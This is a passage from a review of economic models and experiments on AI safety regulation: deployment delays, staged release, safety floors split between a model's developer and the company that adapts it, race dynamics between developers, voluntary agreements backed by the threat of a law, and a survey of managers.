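In the model, the best wait is shortest when safety research barely reduces the risk, because delay then gains little, or when it reduces the risk so fast that little delay is needed. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months.

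That 2.5 percent is too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to wait. Putting the actual death rate into the same model lengthens the delay from eight months to roughly 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the model's case for short delays is still much weaker than the table suggests.

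Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds imperfect safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch soon after the system passes repeatedly and to keep working on it after failures. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. That objection applies better to the rush towards superintelligence than to the pause and testing Bostrom describes just before release, which are close to what governments are asking for.

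He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. Work might move to less careful companies or countries. Badly designed rules might create paperwork without improving safety, and a temporary ban might become permanent. This argument considers only people alive today. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that if future generations count too, a delay that lowered the risk of extinction could in theory be worthwhile even if it were very long.

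Customers may lose less from a delay in development than its length suggests. Li Gan, whose calculations about a cap on monthly risk appeared earlier, considers a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before it resumes development. Because the company's computing power doubles every six months, starting a year late lets it follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version of this plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. But customers would get nothing for the first two years, which no company or government is likely to accept. If safety research is as productive as forecasters' judgments imply, customers would lose less, about 4 percent, under a plan that starts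 with seven and a half months of safety research.

### Waiting to legislate

Governments can also wait before passing AI laws, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that they gain by doing so. The article, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company that can build a factory now or later has the right, but not the obligation, to invest, and this flexibility is worth money when the future is uncertain. A government that has not yet passed an AI law has a similar option. When it legislates, it gives up some of its freedom to respond to what it learns later, and Rinehart thinks it should count this loss as a drawback of the law.

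He argues that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He writes that if the worry is existential risk, detecting a danger matters more than preventing it.

Rinehart does not estimate what the option is worth. As with testing, waiting has value only if the government learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Detecting harm also helps little if nobody can undo it. The argument is strongest against a detailed safety floor or an approval regime, which would be hard to remove if it proved wrong. It is weaker against a disclosure law, because the reports would help a government decide what to do later. The argument also does not imply that developers should release their systems sooner, since a government can ask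 them to test first without passing a law.

### Limited release before general release

A developer can release a system in stages. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can first sell its system to a limited number of people, see what happens, and then either sell it to everyone or withdraw it. This would let society learn something from the system's use without exposing everyone to the harm.

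Developers in the model let too many people use their systems, during and after the test, because they count only the harm they suffer as one citizen among many and because they are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax equal to the damage would make them count everybody's losses, but a developer who is certain that its system is safe expects to pay nothing and releases it anyway. A regulator could instead base the tax on its own estimate of the expected damage. To set the tax correctly, it would have to know how optimistic each developer is, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

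Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can avoid this problem by capping the number of test users and then approving or withdrawing the system based on the evidence. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the rule works even when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Gans, by contrast, finds that making companies liable for damage often works better than restricting them beforehand. Much of the disagreement arises because Gans's model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger.

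Financial regulators already use limited releases. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a scheme in 2015 that lets firms try new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 other regulators have since set up similar schemes.

How well the method works depends on how much a small group can reveal. In the model, a test with n users produces useful information with probability (n/k)^a, where k is the number of users at which information is certain and a, between 0 and 1, governs how quickly the probability rises. The best number of test users is

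n = k × (a × R × N/k)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of k. N is the whole population, and R is the value per person of making an informed decision later, divided by the expected loss from giving one more person access now.

Suppose N is 100 million, a is 0.5 and R is 0.01. If a million users are enough to reveal any harm for certain, the regulator should allow 250,000 users, and the limited release has a 50 percent chance of producing information. If the harm shows for certain only when all 100 million people use the system, the regulator should allow 2,500, and the chance falls to 0.5 percent. Without information, the regulator keeps the system off the market, so in this second case a limited release would hardly ever lead to a general one. Gans's example of AI in schools may be similar, because a trial in a few classrooms would not show how universities and employers respond once every pupil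 has a chatbot.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer can withdraw the system completely after the test and that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. Their method is therefore of little use for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, or for one that could help a single test user make a biological weapon. They also treat the regulator's estimate of the danger as society's own, so their analysis leaves out the possibility that the regulator is too pessimistic and keeps good systems off the market.

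## Models of how a required safety level changes investment

A legal minimum for safety can leave a product less safe than having no rule if two companies share the work of making it safe. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and a second company adapts it into a tool that writes up doctors' notes. If the law requires the finished tool to reach a certain level of safety, the developer may do less safety work because it knows the second company will have to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game to find out when a minimum "backfires" in this way.

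The journal of the US National Academy of Sciences published the work in July 2026. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reported its lesson that rules should be strict and should bind the companies that develop AI models, not only those that apply them. The article's title overstates the game's result. In the game, a weak rule backfires only when it falls mainly on the company that adapts the model, and a weak rule on the developer alone never lowers safety.

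### The game without rules

The regulator first announces two minimum safety levels, one for the developer's model and one for the finished product. The developer then decides how much safety to build in. The adapter, the company that turns the model into a product, sees the result and raises safety further if it wants to or has to. The two companies sell the product and share the revenue. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

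In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies choose, and customers pay more for a safer product. Call the developer's level of safety g and the finished product's level s. Suppose that revenue equals s, that the companies split it equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Their payoffs are then

developer: s/2 − g²

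adapter: s/2 − (s − g)²

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the numbers mean anything.

Solving such a game starts with the last move. The adapter takes g as given. A small increase in safety brings it half of the extra revenue, or 0.5 per unit, and costs it 2(s − g) per unit. It stops when the two are equal, at s − g = 0.25, so it adds 0.25 whatever level the developer chose. The developer therefore expects a final level of g + 0.25. Its payoff, (g + 0.25)/2 − g², is highest at g = 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

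### A weak floor on the finished product

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4 but sets no requirement for the developer. The product already reaches 0.5, but the rule still changes what happens if the developer builds in no safety.

If the developer supplied no safety without the rule, the adapter would still add only its usual 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the adapter has to supply the full 0.4 itself. This costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it still earns 0.04 and stays in business. The developer earns 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. It therefore supplies nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

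When the developer supplies nothing, it earns half the floor, so it does better by cutting back once the floor exceeds 0.375. Floors below 0.375 change nothing, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe, and floors above 0.5 make it safer. A regulator who writes the industry's current practice into law, perhaps with a small allowance for laggards, would set a floor in the harmful range.

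A stricter safety floor on the product alone raises safety, but the adapter bears the cost. With the floor at 0.6, the adapter would drop out if it had to provide all the safety itself. The developer therefore provides about 0.05, just enough to keep the adapter from leaving, and takes nearly all the profit.

### Floors on both companies

Suppose instead that the developer's model must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6. Starting from 0.3, the adapter would prefer to stop at 0.55, but the rule requires 0.6. The developer gains nothing by exceeding 0.3, because a little more would only reduce the adapter's work, and a lot more would cost the developer more than its share of the extra revenue. Each company therefore adds 0.3 and earns 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. The product is safer than it was without rules, and both companies earn more.

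| Floors | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Product 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Developer 0.3, product 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Companies can gain from a rule that only takes choices away from them, because each company pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue. Without the rule, both add less safety than would be best for them jointly.

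A promise would not solve this, because the adapter would break it. Suppose the companies agree to add 0.3 each, and the developer does so. The adapter then earns 0.2125 by adding only 0.25 and 0.21 by adding the promised 0.3, so it adds 0.25. That leaves the developer with 0.185, less than if it had never agreed. Expecting this, the developer goes back to adding 0.25. The floor on the product stops the adapter from cheating, and the floor on the developer stops the developer from leaving nearly everything to the adapter, as it does when the product floor of 0.6 is the only rule. Economists call such a rule a commitment device, because it lets the companies make promises they would otherwise break.

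Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. In the example, both companies would do best with a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product, which would double the product's safety and give each company 0.25. If the developer's floor is always half the product's, both remain better off than without rules until the product floor reaches 1.5. A government that wanted more safety could therefore set floors well above the level the companies asked for before they became worse off than without rules.

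Covering both companies isn't enough if the developer's floor is very low. With a floor of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the other company, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.1, and the product ends up with a safety level of 0.45, again less safe than without rules.

### How general backfiring is

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, some weak floor on the adapter backfires under any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. With the costs used here, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5 if the developer gets 20 percent of revenue, and from about 0.3 to 0.5 if it gets 80 percent. Backfiring is therefore a bigger worry where a few powerful developers sell to many small companies.

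In a fuller version, the companies also choose how well the product performs. Backfiring still occurs in every such game where both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This includes games where work on safety makes performance cheaper or somewhat more expensive to improve. If the companies would invest only in performance without a rule, a weak floor cannot backfire, because there is no safety investment to reduce.

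Renegotiating the split does not always prevent backfiring. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games, using three standard theories of how two parties bargain, and found backfiring under all three. In the one-attribute example, however, bargaining prevents much of it. If the companies choose the split that maximises their joint earnings once they know the rule, a product floor of 0.4 no longer lowers safety. They cut the developer's share to just under 40 percent, and at that share the developer earns slightly more by contributing about 0.2 than by contributing nothing. Only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 still backfire.

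### A supply chain without backfiring

By contrast, in Tsoy's model of a developer selling to competing travel agencies, described earlier, a safety floor never reduces safety, whether it applies to the developer or to the finished products.

After the developer invests in safety data and settles its fees, each adapter decides how much safety training to add using its own data. The adapters then compete for customers. Accidents cost the adapters money, so they want safe products even without a rule.

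In an example with invented numbers, 20 adapters use the same model, and each loses 144/s to accidents, where s measures the safety data behind its product. Each unit of an adapter's own data costs 1. An adapter that supplied all the data itself would have a total cost of 144/s + s, which is lowest at s = 12. The developer's data suit any one adapter less well, but all 20 benefit from them. Suppose n units of the developer's data are worth √n units of an adapter's own, so 25 units are worth 5 and 100 are worth 10.

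An adapter that gets the equivalent of 5 units of safety from the developer adds 7, and one that gets 10 adds 2. The total is 12 in both cases because the adapter pays the same price for every unit and stops when another unit would cost more than it would save in accidents.

If the developer does work worth x to each adapter, it saves the 20 adapters 20x in all. Suppose bargaining gives the developer half of this as higher fees. It then earns 10x and spends x², so its profit is highest at x = 5, where it collects 25 units of data. The industry's total gain, 20x − x², is highest at x = 10, which requires 100 units. The developer therefore collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

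| Rule | Developer's data | Each adapter's data | Safety of each product | All data collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 7 | 12 | 165 |
| Product floor of 10 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 165 |
| Product floor of 15 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 225 |
| Developer floor of 100 | 100 | 2 | 12 | 140 |
| Developer floor of 100, product floor of 15 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 200 |

In this example, the developer's underinvestment means the industry needs more data to reach the same level of safety. A floor on the developer saves the industry 25 units of data but doesn't change safety unless the floor is above 144 units, when the developer's data alone raises every product's safety above 12. A floor on the products makes them safer. The adapters would gain enough from the extra 75 units of developer data to compensate the developer for collecting them, but they can't arrange this because they bargain over fees separately.

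In this model, strict rules can drive companies out of the market. Suppose using the AI is worth 25 to each adapter before it pays for accidents and safety data. Without a rule, each has 25 − 12 − 7 = 6 left. The developer takes half of that in fees, 60 in all, and easily covers the cost of its 25 units of data. Under a product floor of 21, each adapter has about 2.1 left, and the developer's fees come to about 21. The developer can no longer cover its costs, so it leaves the market, even though the adapters would still have gained from using its model. Laufer's game has a similar limit. With the numbers used earlier, nobody makes the product if its floor is above 2, four times the level it reaches without rules, so a floor that strict amounts to a ban and the product's benefits are lost.

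### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the cost formula in Laufer's game and to its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. Competition probably matters least of these, because in Tsoy's calculations an adapter's safety target doesn't depend on how much its rivals spend on safety, and a lone adapter would still top up safety to a target.

The cost formula matters more. In Laufer's game, each further improvement is harder for the adapter, so it stops after adding 0.25. A developer that cuts back therefore ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A floor protects the developer from that loss by forcing the adapter to do more. In the example based on Tsoy's model, the adapters reach 12 without a floor. A floor of 10 doesn't require them to do more, so it gives the developer no new reason to cut back.

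How the developer is paid matters most. In Laufer's game, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, however much the adapter spends to make the product safe. Even in the version with bargaining, the companies agree on the share before the developer invests, so it does not depend on what the developer does afterwards. In Tsoy's model, the companies settle the fee after the developer has invested, so an adapter that faces a large bill for safety training will pay less for the developer's AI model.

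Changing only this feature of Laufer's game removes the backfiring. Suppose the two companies keep the same costs but bargain over a one-off fee after the developer has invested, and split equally whatever is left after the adapter's costs. The adapter now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.5. The developer still supplies 0.25, the product reaches 0.75, and the developer earns 0.1875. If the regulator sets a product floor of 0.7 and the developer supplies nothing, the adapter has to spend 0.49 to earn 0.7. That leaves 0.21 to share, so the developer gets 0.105, less than it earns by supplying 0.25 as before. A floor can only make cutting back less attractive, because the developer now pays half of the adapter's extra costs.

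Which model fits an actual market therefore depends largely on whether a developer that does less for safety has to accept a lower price. A large customer that can test several AI systems before signing a contract may well be able to insist on a lower price for a less safe one, but a small company may not. No customer can pay extra for safety work it can't see, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that buyers of AI often can't tell how safe a product is. If buyers can't tell, the developer in Tsoy's model would lose its reason to invest, and there would be more reason to worry about a requirement backfiring. Neither model uses data on actual contracts or safety spending, so it is unclear how common either situation is.

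Both models also assume that adapters can replace the developer's work. The maker of a tool for doctors' notes can check whether it records the right doses, but it probably can't remove a general-purpose model's knowledge of how to make a virus. Further training by an adapter can even weaken the developer's safeguards. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their game safety never falls when a product passes from one company to the next.

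Neither model fits catastrophes well. Tsoy's model leaves them out, and its adapters would have much less reason to add safety of their own if most of the harm fell on strangers. Laufer's game doesn't exclude catastrophes, but it assumes that customers pay for safety. If customers would pay nothing for protection against a rare disaster, the companies in the game would provide none. A weak floor could then do no damage, but the companies would also have no reason to ask for floors on both of them, because they would gain nothing from them.

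### Where in the supply chain a rule should fall

Several AI laws and bills, including the European Union's AI Act, distinguish companies that develop models from companies that deploy them. One argument for regulating only the deployers is that the danger depends on how a model is used. An essay by Laufer for Fast Company Middle East argues that a rule for one company changes what the others do, so debates over which single company is best placed to prevent harm miss the point.

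In both models, a floor on the developer alone does not make products less safe, but the models differ in how much it helps. In Laufer's example, raising the developer's floor to 0.3 raises the product's safety to 0.55, because the adapter still adds its 0.25. In the example based on Tsoy's model, the adapters do less as the developer does more, so a moderate floor saves money without making products safer. A regulator who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth would do best with floors on both companies, and should set the product floor clearly above current practice. This raises safety in both examples, as long as the floor isn't so strict that the companies give up.

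Subsidies raise the same problem of whom to target. In Tsoy's model, paying part of the adapters' costs for safety data makes products safer whenever the adapters are adding to the developer's safety work. Paying the developer's costs mostly replaces the adapters' work with the developer's.

Liability works differently, because companies can pass it on through prices. Tsoy considers a version of the model in which the developer shares responsibility for accidents, and the companies bargain over both the fee and the adapter's safety training. If a government moves part of the existing liability from the adapter to the developer, nobody's investment changes, because the developer charges a higher fee and everyone's profit stays the same. Adding new liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety training, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages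 investment. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it can't, extra liability acts more like a tax on using AI, and the companies may spend less on safety.

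## Models of racing developers and of the threat of law

A developer and the company that adapts its model both gain when the finished product sells, whereas rival developers compete for the same customers. That competition can lead a developer to cut its safety work even if it would prefer to be cautious.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models AI development as a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all developers' performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. A developer with a safety level of s avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). The winner collects a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, there is no prize and every developer suffers a loss.

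Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 100, and each loses 50 if there is a disaster. Each has 10 units of computing power and two possible plans. The cautious plan puts 9 units into safety and 1 into performance, which gives the developer a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. The fast plan puts 4 units into safety and 6 into performance, which lowers that chance to 80 percent.

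| Plans | Chance of a disaster | Cautious developer expects | Fast developer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 19% | 31 | – |
| One cautious, one fast | 28% | −4 | 48 |
| Both fast | 36% | – | 14 |

A developer gets 48 by going fast and 31 by being careful if its rival is careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 14 by going fast too and loses 4 by being careful. Both therefore go fast and get 14 each, although each would get 31 if both were careful. They do this even though each counts its own loss of 50 from a disaster in full. As in Laufer's game, a rule could leave both better off, but a promise to be careful would not last, because either could gain 17 by breaking it.

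### When helping a laggard makes the race more dangerous

A government may want to help a developer that has fallen behind, for example by paying for some of its computing power. Whether this makes a disaster more likely depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, performance and safety are

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α / p^θ

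If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues solved cases in which the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same computing power, and a subsidy halves the price one of them pays. When θ is high, subsidising the laggard leaves the world less safe than subsidising the leader. When θ is very high, subsidising neither is safest.

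Close races are more dangerous because a small improvement in performance does more to raise a developer's chance of winning. If two developers are level, a 10 percent gain in performance raises a developer's chance from 50 to 52.4 percent. If the leader already has a 90 percent chance, the same gain adds only 0.8 points. Helping the laggard catch up therefore gives both developers more reason to move computing power from safety to performance.

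The result reverses when θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, even one that loses the race. A developer that will probably lose skimps on safety because it has little to gain from protecting the prize. Helping it catch up gives it more to protect. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better unless higher performance makes systems much safer.

A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A company that earned more from a better system would have a reason to hurry even without rivals. A modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often lowers safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

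Cheaper computing power for everyone could also raise or lower the odds of avoiding a disaster, depending on θ. If performance and safety both grow with the square root of computing power and θ is 1.5, doubling spending on both cuts those odds by 16 percent. If θ is 0.5, it raises them by 19 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier AI, so it isn't clear which case applies. Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their results, but checked them by solving the model for many sets of parameter values.

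### Which habits spread in a race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, ask which behavior spreads when developers copy more successful ones. In their model, two developers race to complete a number of steps, here 100. A safe developer pays a small amount for precautions and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and advances faster, here 1.5 steps per round. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. An unsafe developer also has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has won.

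The model measures success per round, so finishing early is valuable in itself. Apart from small sums earned and spent along the way, two safe developers racing each other each get 50 per round, and two unsafe ones each get 75 × (1 − p). An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 150 × (1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Habit that spreads | Better for both developers |
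|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | Safe |

Two developers are better off if both are safe when 50 exceeds 75 × (1 − p), which means the chance of disaster, p, is above 33 percent. But safe development spreads only if it does better for a developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. That requires 50 + 0 to exceed 150 × (1 − p) + 75 × (1 − p), so p must be above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development takes over even though it makes the developers worse off. If unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

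At a 70 percent chance of disaster, a developer that was sure its rival would be safe would choose to be safe too, since being safe would bring it 50 and cutting corners 45. It cuts corners because it can't be sure, and being the only careful one would leave it with nothing. Between 67 and 78 percent, a government might therefore change developers' behaviour by convincing each that the other will be careful. Below 67 percent, reassurance isn't enough, because a developer does better by cutting corners even when its rival is certain to be safe.

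Retaliation doesn't solve the problem either. A developer could start out safe and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round, but by the time it responded, an unsafe rival would be half a step ahead and would keep that lead to the finish.

### Punishment and over-regulation

Safe developers could punish unsafe ones, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. In the model, punishment slows both the unsafe developer and the punisher, and it can help even when it slows them equally. If it stops both completely, punishers outcompete unsafe developers whenever the chance of disaster is above 33 percent, so the dilemma disappears. This happens because an unsafe developer that has been stopped can't win the prize, while two punishers who meet still finish normally and share it.

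Punishment that slows the unsafe developer a lot and the punisher only a little can also suppress fast development that would have been worth the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Suppose punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher then wins the race, so safe development can become the norm even when the chance of disaster is only 10 percent. At that risk, two unsafe developers would have earned 67.5 each, compared with 50 each for two safe ones.

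Han and colleagues also consider rewards, in which a safe developer helps another safe one go faster, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards don't suppress useful risk-taking, but they make safe habits more competitive only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Developers that accept help without giving any also outcompete the givers. They conclude that rewards are better when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, but that punishment may work better when the danger is clearly high.

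Their case against over-regulation depends on counting only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses ten times the developer's, unsafe development would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below about 3 percent, rather than 33 percent. Much of what counts as useful innovation in the model would then be too dangerous, and strong punishment would rarely be excessive.

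### Agreements with penalties for breach

A regulator that punishes all unsafe development needs to know whether the risk is above or below the limit. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that doesn't require this knowledge. Before the race, two developers may agree to develop safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and a developer that signs and then develops unsafely faces punishment from its rival or an outside institution. A developer that openly refuses to sign may develop as fast as it likes.

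Signers develop safely with each other and unsafely with anyone who refuses, so a developer can no longer exploit a careful rival by refusing. Two signers get 50 each. If one refuses, both develop unsafely and each gets 75 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. Refusing therefore brings 37.5 at a 50 percent chance of disaster, which is worse than signing, and 60 at a 20 percent chance, which is better. Signing becomes the better choice when the risk rises above 33 percent, which is also when safety becomes better for both developers, so the regulator doesn't have to know the risk.

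The agreement needs a penalty because without one, a developer could sign and then cut corners against a rival that kept its word, earning 150 × (1 − p). AI developers' promises at the Seoul summit carry no legal penalty, so the model gives little reason to expect developers to keep them under pressure. In Han and colleagues' simulations, some developers signed and then cheated even when agreements carried penalties, if punishing them also hurt the punisher.

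These agreements also don't address harm to outsiders. In the example with tenfold outside harm, society would want caution if the chance of disaster exceeded 3 percent, but developers would still sign only if it exceeded 33 percent.

### How the threat of a law can work

A government request with no penalty may still influence developers if they think ignoring it will lead to a law. Economists developed this idea in work on pollution. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) models a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary agreement under the threat of a law. They followed it with *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

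Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is $30 million. If voluntary measures would remove the threat entirely, a firm that cares only about expected cost would accept measures costing up to $30 million.

The government can also gain from such a bargain, because the first precautions are usually the cheapest. Suppose the cost in millions of dollars is the square of the safety level, so the $100 million required by the law buys a level of 10. The firm's $30 million would guarantee a level of about 5.5, while waiting for the law would give only a 30% chance of a level of 10, or an average of 3.

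| Chance of a law | Most the firm will spend | Safety this buys | Average safety from waiting for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 30% | $30 million | 5.5 | 3 |
| 60% | $60 million | 7.7 | 6 |
| 90% | $90 million | 9.5 | 9 |

If the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, a regulator that cares only about average safety would accept any safety level above 3, and level 3 costs the firm only $9 million. The firm would agree to any level up to 5.5. The level they settle on depends on who bargains better, so a threat worth $30 million may produce much less than $30 million of safety work. Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The firm generally does more voluntarily when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the two sides may agree on the best level for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

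### When the threat is weak

The bargain weakens as legislation becomes less likely. If a law has a 5 percent chance of passing, the firm in the example will spend at most $5 million. Governments may also be most inclined to ask for voluntary action when they can't pass a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that public voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes environmental taxes infeasible. Companies that know about the opposition have little to fear from ignoring a request.

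The firm also has to believe that its voluntary measures will make a law less likely. If they would cut the chance of a law only from 30 to 20 percent, they are worth $10 million to the firm. If legislators will pass the law anyway, the measures won't help the firm avoid it, although the firm might still want a head start on compliance.

An agreement that no court can enforce may achieve less than a law weakened by lobbying. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant 2004) extends the threat model by letting the firm lobby to weaken the law, and assumes that the only punishment for breaking an agreement is that the law follows. In an example where costs rise with the square of effort, suppose lobbying would reduce the effort the law requires to 64 percent of the ideal level. The firm would accept an agreement at up to 80 percent, because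 an agreement also saves it the cost of lobbying. But if it gives next period's costs only half the weight of today's, it will keep an agreement only up to 57 percent, so the weakened law would achieve more. A firm may also sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, to delay the law.

When there are several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation. Suppose each of ten companies expects to lose $30 million from a possible law, and the industry could avert the law by spending $100 million in total on safety measures. Four companies could split the cost at $25 million each. If one dropped out, the other three would have to pay $33 million each, more than the $30 million they would each save, so the agreement would fail. All four therefore have a reason to stay, while the other six pay nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson,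 2000) similarly finds that some companies have an incentive to take part despite this free-riding. However, Segerson and Miceli find that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

Experience with voluntary environmental programmes suggests expecting only modest results. The magazine *Resources* (2007) reported that such programmes appeared able to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions by about 5 percent at most. Many offered companies incentives to join, which is a different kind of pressure from a credible threat of law.

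### Rivals outside the jurisdiction

A developer would lose more from a law that doesn't apply to its foreign rivals. Suppose it would lose $60 million in sales to them on top of the $100 million cost of compliance. If the chance of legislation is 30 percent, it would pay up to $48 million to avoid the law. But voluntary delays may also cost it sales, and that loss counts toward the $48 million. Legislators may also hesitate to pass a law that helps foreign companies. If this lowers the chance of a law to 10 percent, the developer would pay at most $16 million. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate AI too little because they want to outcompete other countries.

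Foreign rivals also reduce what a domestic rule can achieve. In the example with two plans, requiring one developer to be cautious while the other goes fast lowers the chance of a disaster from 36 to 28 percent if either developer can cause one. If only the winner can cause one, the chance falls only from 20 to about 19 percent, because the fast developer wins 86 percent of the time. A government with a large market can reduce this problem by applying its law to every developer that sells there, but it has much less influence over a company that can do without those customers.

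### A simulated regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these pressures in a simulation of 40 months. Six developers compete for customers and funding while a regulator can request voluntary commitments, order audits or impose sanctions. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions of the developers, funders and regulator.

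The simulation can't yet show what a regulator accomplishes. Dave and colleagues use it to study how keeping parts of AI tests secret affects the scores, and all their reported runs have a regulator with the same settings. In the runs with fixed rules, they also set developers' reactions in advance, so that each recent intervention against a developer moves 2 percent of its budget from research and development to safety, up to a limit of 6 percent. They suggest further study of whether audits can enforce voluntary safety commitments.

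## Experiments with managers, the public and players of a race game

Models predict how companies will behave, but they can't show whether anyone behaves that way. Experiments can help, because researchers can give information or rules to some people, chosen at random, and compare their behavior with everyone else's. Nobody has done this with the few frontier developers, and a government is unlikely to choose at random which ones to regulate. Researchers have instead studied managers at companies that use AI, online participants who play the part of developers, and members of the public.

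### What managers said they would do

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, asked more than a thousand American managers about their plans for AI after telling some of them about laws that might apply to it. The detailed results are in an earlier working paper by the same four researchers, Lee, Larsen and colleagues' *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019). It covers 1,245 managers surveyed in August 2019, all of whom worked in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport, at companies with at least 50 employees.

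Every manager first read that early users of AI were beginning to profit from it. The next paragraph depended on the group:

- The comparison group read that managers would have to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The text did not mention any law.
- The second group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress. It would make companies disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency.
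- The third group read about the regulator for their own industry. Health care managers learned that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to approve AI products before sale. Transport managers learned that their regulator preferred voluntary guidance, and retail managers that theirs would probably require them to assess and disclose the effects of their AI.
- The fourth group read a reminder that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already covered AI.
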